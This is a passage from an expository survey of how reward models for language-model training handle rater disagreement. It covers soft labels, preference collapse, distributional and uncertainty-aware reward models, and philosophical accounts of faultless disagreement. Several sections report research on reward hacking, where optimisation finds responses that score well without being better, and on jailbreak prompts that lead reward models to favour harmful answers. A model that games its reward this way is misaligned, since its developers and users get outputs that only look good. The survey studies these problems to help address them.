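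Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on a dataset from Anthropic, in which raters chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. The tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7 per cent of these prompts, one trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did so for 52.4 per cent, and one trained on both did so for 25.1 per cent. The combined model had no input indicating which question the raters had answered. The disagreement in its training data came from mixing the two questions, so raters with identical values could have produced it.

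### Optimising a language model against the scores

The next stage of training can turn a small lead into a nearly certain choice. Following the formulation in Liu and colleagues, the developer looks for the language model $\pi$ that maximises

$$E_\pi[r] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score of the model's responses. The second is the penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $\tau$ sets its strength. At the maximum, the odds of producing A instead of B are

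$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\, e^{(r_A-r_B)/\tau}$$

If the starting model produces A and B equally often and soft labels give A a lead of 0.41, the optimised model chooses A over B 60 per cent of the time when $\tau$ is 1, which matches the raters. It chooses A 69 per cent of the time when $\tau$ is 0.5 and 98 per cent when $\tau$ is 0.1. With a weak penalty, the 40 per cent who prefer B will hardly ever see it, even though the reward model recorded their share correctly.

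In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call this preference collapse, in which optimisation amplifies majority views and makes responses less diverse. They propose replacing the single reward model with a small set in which the share of models that favour A matches the share of raters who do. By this standard, a single model that ranks A first implies that every rater prefers A. Its squared error on a 60/40 pair is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and no single ranking can do better. In their experiments, sets of reward models had a lower average error than the best possible single model. But this error is calculated from rankings of responses, so it does not show how much minority taste disappears from a trained language model's writing.

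Fang and colleagues optimised a language model using reward models trained on MultiPref. They judged the results on 500 prompts with a larger reward model, which stood in for the true quality of the responses. Soft and majority labels did about equally well when the reward model only picked the best of several finished responses, but during reinforcement learning, response quality fell quickly with majority labels. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which optimisation finds responses that score well without being better. Because the larger reward model gives only one score per response, the results are evidence that majority labels can harm overall quality, but they do not show whether people with minority preferences lost more than others.

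A developer might not notice such a loss, because common evaluations favour decisive answers too. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to judge MultiPref pairs, it named a winner for 73.8 per cent of diverging pairs and 73.1 per cent of agreed ones, but for only 42.6 per cent of ties. They also examined six underspecified prompts from WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. On each prompt, one of the competing models asked the user what they meant, and the judge marked that response down in five of the six cases. Asking for clarification is a reasonable response to an ambiguous request, but a developer who relied on these scores would train the model not to ask.

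### When the standard model is adequate

The standard model gives each response a single score, uses a simple loss, and can learn from pairs that have only one vote each. It is also hard to improve on at predicting which response raters will choose. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the models trained on majority labels matched the raters' choices 66.3 per cent of the time on MultiPref and 68.3 per cent on HelpSteer2. Their best distributional reward model, which predicts a range of scores for each response, did only 0.1 percentage points better on each dataset.

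Majority labels also make sense when disagreement is random error. If one response is better and each rater independently has an 80 per cent chance of recognising it, the majority of a panel of five will be right 94 per cent of the time. A soft label would record that about a fifth of the raters chose the other response, but the developer has no reason to preserve their mistakes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more general condition under which Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by average benefit. Each rater's judgement of a response must equal the response's average benefit plus a random deviation. The deviations must be independent, follow the same distribution for every response, and allow close comparisons to go either way. Ordinary bell-shaped deviations meet this condition, so the standard model can be adequate even if raters are often inconsistent.

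The condition fails if errors consistently favour one kind of response. If raters often miss false claims in long, technical answers, their deviations differ between short and long responses, and more votes will only make the reward model reproduce their mistake more precisely. The condition also fails in the example with gains of 1 and 10, where the raters made no errors.

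## Reward models that represent disagreement and ignorance separately

A single score cannot show whether raters disagree about a response or the reward model has too little data to judge it. Researchers have therefore supplemented the score with two quantities. The first is the spread, $s$, the standard deviation of the scores that different raters would give the response. The second, $u$, is the model's uncertainty about its estimate of the average score.

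Suppose half of all raters would give a response 2 out of 10 and the other half would give it 8. The average is 5 and the spread $s$ is 3. After four ratings, the standard error of the average, a simple measure of $u$, is 3/√4 = 1.5. After 900 ratings it is 3/√900 = 0.1. More ratings bring $u$ close to zero but leave $s$ at 3.

### A spread of scores across raters

A mean-and-variance reward model gives each response an average score $r$ and a spread $s$. It treats each rater's score as a random draw from a bell curve with that average and spread, and assumes that the rater prefers the response with the higher draw. The chance of preferring A is then

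$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed this kind of model in 1927. The Bradley–Terry model is similar but assumes the same amount of noise for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a mean-and-variance model on plain choices between A and B.

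Zhang and colleagues used labels that also recorded ties and the strength of each preference. Their model counts a difference of less than 0.5 between a rater's two scores as a tie, a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. These labels can distinguish between two pairs that would both get a 50/50 vote on a form that offered only A and B. If the raters' differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 for one pair, the model predicts 68 per cent ties and almost no significant preferences. If the standard deviation is 2 for the other, it predicts 20 per cent ties and 45 per cent significant preferences.

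They also accounted for the correlation between a rater's two scores, since a strict rater may mark both responses down without preferring either. During training, the model subtracts $2\rho s_A s_B$ from the variance of the difference, where the correlation $\rho$ is larger when more raters called the pair a tie.

Their other distributional model predicts what share of raters will give a response each rating from 1 to 5. It measures how divisive a response is by multiplying the predicted shares for 1 and 5. The product is largest, at 0.25, when the model predicts that half the raters will give the response a 1 and the other half a 5.

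Both models learned from human raters' labels. Zhang and colleagues tested them the same way as the standard models, using AUROC to measure how well they detected diverging pairs.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, plain choices | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
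| Mean and variance, graded labels | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues report a gain of 0.16 in AUROC over standard reward models. Part of this gain comes from the standard models scoring below 0.5, the level of random guessing. The best results beat chance by less, with AUROCs of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2. At an AUROC of 0.615, if a developer flagged the half of the pairs with the highest scores, about 47 per cent of the flagged pairs would diverge. This assumes that 39 per cent of all pairs diverge, as in MultiPref, and that the scores of diverging and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width.

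A weak detector can still help people choose which prompts to review. Zhang and colleagues applied the ratings model to the responses of five leading language models on the WildBench benchmark, then read the 50 prompts with the highest predicted divisiveness. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and eight were underspecified. Comparing these counts with those for 50 randomly chosen prompts would show how much the ranking helped.

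### What pairwise choices leave undetermined

Plain choices between A and B do not contain enough information to determine the spread. Fang and colleagues prove this by multiplying every average score and every standard deviation by the same positive constant $c$:

$$\frac{c\,r_A - c\,r_B}{\sqrt{c^2 s_A^2 + c^2 s_B^2}} = \frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}$$

The constant cancels, so every choice probability stays the same. For example, a lead of 0.25 with a combined standard deviation of 1 gives a 60/40 vote, and so does a lead of 2.5 with a combined standard deviation of 10.

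Raters only compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts. The model would fit the votes equally well if we multiplied the spreads for one prompt by ten and left those for another unchanged. A trained network will still produce a spread for each prompt, but comparing spreads across prompts depends on how the network generalises, which the votes do not fully determine.

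The votes on a single pair also cannot show which response is divisive, because only the sum of the two variances affects the choice. Models that predict a probability for each rating, such as the one in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), have the same problem. In that model, the probability that A wins is the probability that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. If every rater would give A a 3, while 60 per cent would give B a 1 and 40 per cent a 5, A wins 60 per cent of the votes. A also wins 60 per cent if every rater would give B a 3, while 60 per cent would give A a 5 and 40 per cent a 1.

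*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* interprets a wide distribution as low model confidence and a distribution with several peaks as disagreement among raters. The choices alone cannot support this distinction, because two peaks could mean either that raters are divided or that the model has not yet learned whether a response is good or bad. The method can also use labels of good, normal or bad for each response, which help place the scores on a common scale but do not separate $s$ from $u$.

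The graded labels that Zhang and colleagues used largely avoid the scaling problem, because the boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5 fix the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the scores and spreads by ten would turn most ties into significant preferences, and the model would no longer fit the labels. But the boundaries only fix the scale if raters mean roughly the same thing by "slightly better", which is doubtful given how differently the two companies' raters graded HelpSteer3-Preference.

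Even a well-measured spread combines fixed differences of taste with rater inconsistency, which, as Saravanan and colleagues proved, anonymous forced choices cannot separate.

### Two thresholds that fix the scale

Fang and colleagues determine the spread by adding labels for single responses, which they call anchors. Each label records whether a response's score reaches a low threshold $t_1$ and a high threshold $t_2$, which amounts to sorting responses into bad, normal and good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of reaching the two thresholds, the bell curve gives

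$$q_1 = \Phi\left(\frac{r - t_1}{s}\right), \qquad q_2 = \Phi\left(\frac{r - t_2}{s}\right)$$

Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the values at which $\Phi$ equals $q_1$ and $q_2$. Then $r - t_1 = s z_1$ and $r - t_2 = s z_2$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the spread, and substituting it into the first gives the average:

$$s = \frac{t_2 - t_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = t_1 + s z_1$$

For example, suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 84 per cent of raters put a response above the low threshold and 50 per cent put it above the high one, $z_1$ is 1 and $z_2$ is 0, so the average is 1 and the spread is 2. If 98 per cent put another response above the low threshold and the other figure is still 50 per cent, $z_1$ is about 2, so the average is still 1 but the spread is only about 1. A single threshold would give one equation for two unknowns, the average and the spread.

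The researchers first tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true averages and spreads. The model with anchors estimated both more accurately than the same model without them, and it remained more accurate when the researchers randomly changed up to 40 per cent of the anchor labels.

They then used four preference datasets. Human raters labelled MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, while ten reward models took the place of raters in PersonalLLM. Fang and colleagues trained on soft labels and discarded every pair with an exactly even vote, so the training data lacked the most divided pairs.

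The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The anchor results are ranges because the anchor labels came from three sources.

| Training data and benchmark | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | Mean and variance | Mean and variance with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.7–83.1% |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 60.4% | 60.9% | 60.5–61.3% |
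| HelpSteer2, RewardBench | 87.1% | 88.2% | 87.6–88.8% |
| HelpSteer2, PPE-P | 60.4% | 60.4% | 61.3–61.8% |

The gain is large for models trained on MultiPref and tested on RewardBench, but at most 1.4 percentage points on the human preferences in PPE-P.

These gains are harder to interpret because the anchor labels came from other models. Fang and colleagues used either an existing reward model or one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. The existing reward model alone had an accuracy of 93.1 per cent on RewardBench. Some of the improvement may come from learning from a stronger model's ratings rather than from a better estimate of the spread. A researcher could separate the two explanations by giving the same anchor labels to a model that predicts only an average score.

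The equations for $s$ and $r$ also need the share of raters who put a response above each threshold, but each anchor source gave only one verdict on each response. The reward model can still learn a share by pooling responses it treats as similar, but that share then reflects how predictable the judge is as well as how much people disagree. On the real datasets, Fang and colleagues report the accuracy and calibration of the predicted choices and show that the anchors weaken the correlation between $r$ and $s$. These results do not show whether the predicted spread matches the spread of human ratings. Researchers could use the individual human ratings in HelpSteer2 both to supply anchors and to check this.

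### The model's uncertainty about its own scores

A model can predict an average score and a spread for any response, including one unlike anything in its training data. To represent its ignorance, it also needs $u$. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four common ways of estimating it:

- An ensemble of small networks, called heads, which all use the same numerical representation of the response
- An ensemble of adapters, small sets of extra parameters that modify the language model itself
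- Monte Carlo dropout, applied to a language model whose own probabilities serve as scores
- A Bayesian linear head, which computes the score as a weighted sum and places a probability distribution over the weights

In the first three methods, $u$ is the standard deviation of the scores across ensemble members or dropout runs. This can be misleading because a Bradley–Terry model's predictions depend only on differences between scores. Suppose one head gives A and B scores of 1.4 and 1, and another gives them 11.4 and 11. Both heads predict the same preference between A and B, but the standard deviation of A's score is 7.1. For the two ensembles, *RewardUQ* therefore adds a training penalty that keeps the scores centred around zero. A second penalty keeps each member close to its own random starting values so that the members stay different. The estimate of $u$ therefore depends partly on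 how strong the developer makes the second penalty.

The Bayesian head represents a response as a list of numbers $z$ and calculates

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum (z^+ - z^-)(z^+ - z^-)^\top$$

where the sum covers all training pairs, $z^+$ and $z^-$ represent the preferred and the rejected response, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the model assumes small weights at the start. With only one feature, responses that differ by 1 in every pair, and $\lambda = 1$, the matrix $H$ is just the number $n + 1$ after $n$ pairs. A response with $z = 1$ then has an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, which is 0.1 after 99 pairs.

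Swapping the preferred and rejected responses does not change $H$, so the votes do not affect $u$. The value of $u$ is 0.1 whether the raters in those 99 pairs were unanimous or evenly split. This makes the Bayesian head less likely to count disagreement as ignorance. However, $u$ has this property because *RewardUQ* simplifies the full formula to save computation, leaving out the weights that reflect how uncertain the predicted choice is for each pair.

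*RewardUQ* turns $u$ into an interval around each score and calls a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. To rank the methods, it rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors:

$$\text{score} = \frac{C_{\text{right}}}{N_{\text{right}} + 0.2\,N_{\text{wrong}}} - \frac{C_{\text{wrong}}}{N_{\text{wrong}} + 0.2\,N_{\text{right}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of right or wrong predictions, and $C$ is the number of those that are confident. If a model is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs, and is confident in 480 of its right answers and 40 of its wrong ones, its score is 480/840 − 40/360 = 0.46.

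The study trained the models on three datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs and tested them on RewardBench. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads did better on the smallest dataset, UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that train only a head did much better when they started from a language model already fine-tuned as a reward model on about 26 million pairs. Scores improved less and less as models grew, which the study attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

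These results show which estimates help identify a reward model's mistakes. They do not test whether the estimates respond to human disagreement, because RewardBench records only one preferred response per pair and an AI system provided UltraFeedback's labels.

### What the Bernoulli assumption hides

*RewardUQ* assumes that every vote is a Bernoulli draw with a probability that depends only on the difference between two fixed scores. All the noise in the labels comes from the draw, so the scores have epistemic uncertainty but no aleatoric uncertainty. Under this assumption, $u$ shrinks towards zero with enough data, even if the raters remain divided.

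The assumption hides any systematic differences between raters. In the earlier example of two equal groups, 95 per cent of one group and 25 per cent of the other choose the shorter response. The Bernoulli model gives every rater the same 60 per cent probability of choosing it. The model cannot represent the fact that a rater who chose the shorter response last time will probably do so again.

Ignoring these habits can also make $u$ much too small. Suppose ten raters from this population each judge 100 pairs that differ only in length. If the 1,000 votes were independent coin tosses, the standard error of the share choosing the shorter response would be √(0.24/1,000) = 0.015. But the votes come from only ten people, and the variance between groups is 0.1225. The true standard error is

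$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1225}{10} + \frac{0.1175}{1{,}000}} = 0.11$$

or about seven times as large. In roughly one panel in nine, at least eight of the ten raters will belong to the same group. If eight of them want brevity, the expected share is 81 per cent instead of 60, and the model will be confident in the wrong figure. Another thousand votes from the same raters would barely help, whereas a few votes from each of a hundred new raters would.

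The appendix of *RewardUQ* describes an alternative, used in some other studies, that adds bell-shaped noise to the scores before the coin toss. The noise flattens the logistic curve and pulls the predicted choices towards 50/50. Because the noise is drawn afresh for each vote, this version also treats a rater's successive votes as unrelated. A model can represent lasting differences between raters only if its data show which votes came from the same person.

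### Discounting the reward by both quantities

A developer can use $u$ to make a language model more cautious. Several of the studies that *RewardUQ* reviews subtract a penalty from uncertain scores to reduce reward hacking. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) also discounts rewards when raters disagree.

In this method, an ensemble estimates the long-run value of each action, and the standard deviation across its members measures epistemic uncertainty. Several annotators score the same action, and the standard deviation of their scores measures what Singha calls preference uncertainty. The reward counts less in training as either quantity increases. Singha reports up to 93.6 per cent fewer incidents of reward hacking than with nine other methods, and almost no safety violations when the annotations contained 10 to 30 per cent noise.

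The agents moved around small grids or controlled simulated walking and hopping robots, and three synthetic annotators provided the scores. The experiments involved no human raters or language models. The results therefore show that the discount can work when the researcher designs both the misleading reward and the disagreement that signals it.

Singha assumes that the likely error in a reward grows with both kinds of uncertainty. With human raters, this assumption can fail in two ways. If all the raters miss the same false claim, they agree, and the faulty response gets no discount. If raters disagree because their tastes differ, the discount lowers the reward even though nobody has made a mistake.

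The penalty for ignorance disappears as data accumulate, but the penalty for disagreement remains. Suppose a simple version of the method subtracts half of $u$ and half of $s$ from each score. Response A has an average of 1 and a spread of 2, response C has an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.4, and both start with a $u$ of 0.4. The discounted scores are −0.2 for A and 0.1 for C. With unlimited votes, $u$ falls to zero and the scores rise to 0 and 0.3, so C still wins. Without the penalty for spread, A would win by 1 to 0.5. The penalty for disagreement therefore permanently favours responses that divide people less. A developer may want this for some topics, but it is a decision about whom to please, not a correction for unreliable data.

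Fang and colleagues tested a similar discount on a language model's responses, scoring each response by a low percentile of its distribution instead of the average. For the 10th percentile, this means subtracting 1.28 times $s$ from the average. When the reward model picked the best of several responses, lower percentiles led to better choices. In a separate reinforcement learning test, the model without anchors soon showed reward hacking, while the models with anchors remained stable. A larger reward model was again used in place of human judges, so the effect on people with minority tastes is unknown.

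### Choosing which pairs get more labels

An active learning system that treats stable disagreement as ignorance keeps requesting votes that add little information. Some methods that *RewardUQ* reviews run this risk because they treat a small difference between two scores as a sign of uncertainty.

The following comparison shows how large the waste is. It treats each pair separately, with a uniform prior on the share of raters who prefer A, and measures the value of a vote as the expected reduction in the variance of the estimated share.

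| Votes so far (A to B) | Entropy of the next vote | Variance of the estimated share | Expected reduction from one more vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 20 | 0.97 bits | 0.0045 | 0.00009 |
| 2 to 0 | 0.81 bits | 0.0375 | 0.0075 |

A system that selects pairs by the entropy of the next vote would choose the pair with 50 votes, but one more vote on the other pair would reduce the variance of the estimated share almost 90 times as much. A system that selects pairs by that variance would choose the other pair. Disagreement among the members of an ensemble is meant to provide a similar measure. But as the results on facial expressions suggested, members trained on majority labels can disagree because the raters were split. A system that relied on the ensemble would then collect more votes on the pairs where they help least.

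The opposite mistake is to conclude too early that a split vote reflects lasting disagreement. If 90 per cent of all raters prefer the same response, a random panel of five will split three to two about 8 per cent of the time. A developer who preserved every such split would mistake some sampling noise for differences in values.

*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data* (ICML 2026) proposes a credal model designed to avoid both mistakes. A credal model works with a set of plausible probabilities instead of a single one. It might place the share of raters who prefer A between 40 and 80 per cent. One part of the network estimates the average preference, and another estimates how widely preferences vary. The two parts learn along separate paths, so errors in one estimate are not used to adjust the other.

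The proposed rule sends under-sampled pairs to more raters and keeps disagreement in the labels where it appears genuine. A pair with a three-to-two vote would go to more raters. With a uniform prior, the estimated share of raters who prefer the leading response has a standard deviation of 0.17, so the population could easily favour either response. After a vote of 30 to 20, the standard deviation is 0.07, and further votes are unlikely to reveal a near-consensus.

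On synthetic data with known true values, the model ranked items by epistemic uncertainty substantially better than an ordinary ensemble did, and its aleatoric estimates remained accurate. On a subset of HelpSteer3 where human raters disagreed, the epistemic and aleatoric estimates were strongly correlated in the ensemble and much less so in the new model. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the new model separates the two kinds of uncertainty, because two meaningless estimates would also be uncorrelated. The two kinds may also really be correlated to some degree, as they were for the photographs that Mucsányi and colleagues studied.

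The routing rule has been tested only in a preliminary simulation with held-out raters, where it sent items in the predicted direction. A developer could run a stronger test by collecting 20 or 30 new votes on pairs from both routes. If the rule works, the estimated shares should change substantially for the pairs it marked as under-sampled and very little for the others.

Even if a rule passed this test, it would treat a split that arose because some raters missed an error as a difference in values and preserve it. The developer should therefore have someone check the facts in each pair of responses first.

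## When disagreement is a fact to model and when a question has no single answer

A fact check can settle a split vote only if the raters disagree about a fact, and many preference labels record something else. When a rater marks response A as the better one, a developer can take the label as an answer to any of three questions:

1. Which response is better?
2. What share of a population prefers A?
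3. What does this particular user prefer?

Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose response A and 40 choose response B. If the developer wants to know which response is better, and A is better, the 40 are wrong and the developer can correct their labels. If the developer wants to know what share of people prefer A, the 40 votes are accurate, and deleting them would change the estimate from 60 per cent to 100. If the developer wants to give each user the response they prefer, acting on the corrected labels would give 40 people the one they like less.

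The share of people who prefer one response can have a definite value even when neither response is better. There may be no truth about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, but it can be true that 60 per cent of adults in a country prefer gold.

Rating forms often hide the difference because "better" has two uses in ordinary speech. Iacona illustrates both with wine in *Faultless or Disagreement*. Two connoisseurs taste a €100 Barolo and a €100 Barbaresco, and each calls a different one better. They soon drop the subject, because each meant only "I prefer this one". Then a friend says the Barolo is no better than his own €0.99 wine. The connoisseurs argue with him because they think anyone with enough experience would agree with them.

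A rater who clicks "A is better" could mean that they prefer A or that A is more accurate. If two raters mean different things, their votes do not really conflict. Developers can avoid this confusion by asking "Which do you prefer?" and "Which is more accurate?" separately. Even small changes in framing can affect the labels. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. They were less likely to say that an outfit broke the code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited.

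### What raters are for

The right question to ask depends on why the developer consults raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can give evidence about facts, including what a community believes or prefers. Or they can exercise authority on behalf of the public, so that their choices bind the developer.

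OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT is one of Coyne's examples of extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject rater applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time. Under extension, a rater can be wrong even about a matter of taste, because the task is to predict what the designers would choose.

If raters give evidence about a fact, a split vote means some of them are mistaken. A majority vote improves on a single rater only if raters are more often right than wrong. Coyne recommends choosing raters for their expertise.

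If raters give evidence about a population's preferences, how they split is what the developer is measuring, and removing raters for disagreeing with one another would distort the result. A single user's choice is the same kind of evidence, but only about that user's preferences.

When raters have the authority to decide, their vote can settle what to do without showing that the losing side was mistaken. Coyne compares these raters to a small legislature. They need to be a random or representative selection of the public, and the developer has to consent to follow their decisions. Majority rule is the usual default, but Coyne thinks choosing a voting rule takes further moral argument. People have more reason to accept losing one vote if they can expect to win others, and a group that is always the same outvoted 40 per cent can't expect that.

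| Role of the raters | What a split vote means | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | Some raters misjudged what the designers want, or the instructions do not cover the case | The designers decide and correct the label |
| Evidence about a fact | Some raters are mistaken | Consult people with relevant expertise and keep one label |
| Evidence about preferences | The population is divided | Sample the population fairly and record the share |
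| Authority | The public's representatives disagree about what to do | Apply an agreed voting rule and accept the result |

Some of these roles can be combined. A jury has authority partly because its members come from the public and partly because its verdicts tend to be true. Extension can include evidence if the designers want an accurate answer. But extension and authority are incompatible, because a panel selected for agreeing with the designers cannot act independently of them. Coyne warns that a developer who presents such a panel as speaking for the public may appear to have handed over responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control of it.

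Vague instructions can lead some raters to apply a policy and others to report their own preferences. OpenAI told its raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whose idea of harm they should apply. Suppose half the raters follow what they take to be company policy and choose A 90 per cent of the time, while the other half report their own preferences and choose A 30 per cent of the time. The vote is 60/40 for A, although the raters who reported their own preferences mostly chose B. The 60 per cent measures neither the policy nor public opinion. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters often agree so little, and calls for experiments on how instructions affect raters.

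### Disagreement without a mistake

Philosophers have debated whether two people can contradict each other without either being at fault. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2004) defines this as a case where one person believes a claim, the other believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. For example, Olivia believes that Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes that Picasso is better. Both know the paintings well and have thought carefully, and it seems neither ought to change her mind.

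A short argument appears to rule this out:

1. If Matisse is better, Felicity believes something untrue.
2. If Matisse is not better, Olivia believes something untrue.
3. It is a mistake to believe something untrue.
4. One of them has therefore made a mistake.

Realists hold that when two people disagree, even about taste, one of them is wrong, although perhaps nobody can find out which. Kölbel objects that this fails to explain why people treat different disputes so differently. People who disagree about how many others are in a room assume that somebody has miscounted and check again, but they see nothing to investigate when they disagree about whether sardines are tasty.

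A milder form of realism separates two kinds of fault, holding a false belief and forming a belief badly. In *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, Hu (2020) defends a version in which one person believes something false but both have followed the rules for forming beliefs. Kölbel finds it puzzling that a flawless method could lead someone to a false belief about beauty. *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* (2021) is stricter, counting a disagreement as faultless only if it involves neither kind of fault.

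Another reply is that Olivia and Felicity are each describing their own preferences, so they do not contradict each other. Kölbel wants to hold that they do contradict each other and that neither is at fault. Relativists like him do this by making the truth of a judgement depend on a standard of taste, so the same claim can be true by Olivia's standard and false by Felicity's.

Iacona accepts the short argument and denies that anything is left to explain. The two connoisseurs were faultless, but each only reported a preference, so they did not disagree. They did disagree with their friend, and in that dispute somebody was wrong. According to Iacona, the idea of faultless disagreement comes from cases where it is unclear how the speakers are using "better". By contrast, Schafer (2011) argues in *Faultless Disagreement and Aesthetic Realism* that a realist can accept faultless disagreement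 about taste.

A developer can decide what to do with a label without settling this debate. On all of these accounts except the strictest realism, when two careful raters disagree because their tastes differ, neither needs correcting. But a label about taste can still come from an ordinary mistake. In one of Kölbel's examples, a man thinks one actress is prettier than another only because he has forgotten what the second looks like. A rater makes the same kind of mistake if they prefer a short answer because the end of the longer one was off the screen.

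*Disagreement, Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that a faultless disagreement never rationally requires either side to change its view. A rater who learns that 60 per cent of raters got a different answer to a sum has a reason to check the calculation, but a rater who learns that 60 per cent prefer a different poem has no such reason to reconsider. Showing raters the vote and asking them to reconsider therefore makes sense for questions of fact, but for questions of taste it mainly encourages conformity.

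### Options that one person cannot rank

Some choices have no single answer even for one person. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two items can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

Suppose someone thinks that neither of two careers, medicine or music, would be better for them. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary in medicine would make medicine the better choice. But the person may still think neither is better even with the higher salary, in which case the careers were not equal to begin with.

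One explanation is that the careers cannot be compared at all. *Parity and Comparability* describes how Chang rejects this explanation, then rejects the alternative that "better" is vague. Applied to the careers, the argument against incomparability starts with a miserable music career that is clearly worse than the medical one, then improves it in small steps. If no small step can make two comparable things incomparable, the original careers must be comparable too. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) objects that "comparable" is itself vague. The argument would then resemble the puzzle in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap.

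Whether we call the relation parity or incomparability, a reward model with a single score has trouble representing it. Let A⁺ be response A with a small flaw removed. Suppose a rater prefers A⁺ to A 95 per cent of the time but cannot rank either of them against B, and so splits evenly when the form forces a choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the even splits mean that A and A⁺ both have the same score as B:

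$$r_{A^+} - r_A = (r_{A^+} - r_B) - (r_A - r_B) = 0 - 0 = 0$$

The model then predicts that the rater will prefer A⁺ to A only half the time. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that giving each response a range of values, which seems a natural solution, cannot represent parity either.

Developers can also use the small improvement as a test. A rater who is nearly indifferent between A and B should usually choose A⁺ over B, because any small advantage can decide the matter, but a rater who cannot rank A and B will remain undecided. Developers have to track each rater's choices, because a panel evenly split between raters with firm, opposite tastes would also stay divided.

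Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, attribute this kind of indecision to conflicting priorities within one person. Their model adds up the considerations in favour of each option separately, giving totals $s_A$ and $s_B$. The sum of the two totals measures how much is at stake, and the difference measures how clearly one option wins. Someone choosing whether a runaway trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich is indifferent because both totals are low, whereas someone choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers is conflicted because both are high.

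For example, a rater who values both honesty and kindness might compare a blunt and a gentle review of a poem, with $s_A = 0.45$ and $s_B = 0.40$. For two nearly identical greetings, the totals might be 0.05 and 0. The difference is 0.05 in both cases, so a model that uses only the difference will treat the two pairs alike, and a single tie button would not separate them either. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. The simulated people reported indecision according to the researchers' model, so the gain with human raters could be smaller.

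### Several acceptable answers

A forced choice also hides agreement that more than one response is acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge responses to prompts about local culture, religion, language and politics. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants marked each response as acceptable or not. Participants accepted more than one response 70 per cent of the time. For 85 of the 107 prompts (79 per cent), at least two responses each had majority support, so keeping only the most popular response would discard at least one that most participants accepted.

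Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses overall, or 65 per cent. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of the prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support, so the observed 79 per cent does not show that they agreed on which responses were acceptable. All three participants accepted two or more of the same responses for 21.5 per cent of prompts, compared with about 18 per cent expected by chance.

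Participants' written reasons are better evidence that they accepted responses on purpose. For a prompt about the use of Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a response with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and how private companies communicate. But a participant who accepts two responses may still strongly prefer one of them, so a developer needs to ask about both acceptability and preference.

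### Objections to keeping every disagreement

Fleisig and colleagues use the term perspectivism for research that treats variation among labels as meaningful. One objection is that opinions do not change facts. If 40 per cent of raters approve a dangerous dose of a medicine, a soft label of 0.4 would train the reward model to predict 40 per cent approval, when it should score that response as low as possible. The majority can also be wrong, for example when only a pharmacist notices the error.

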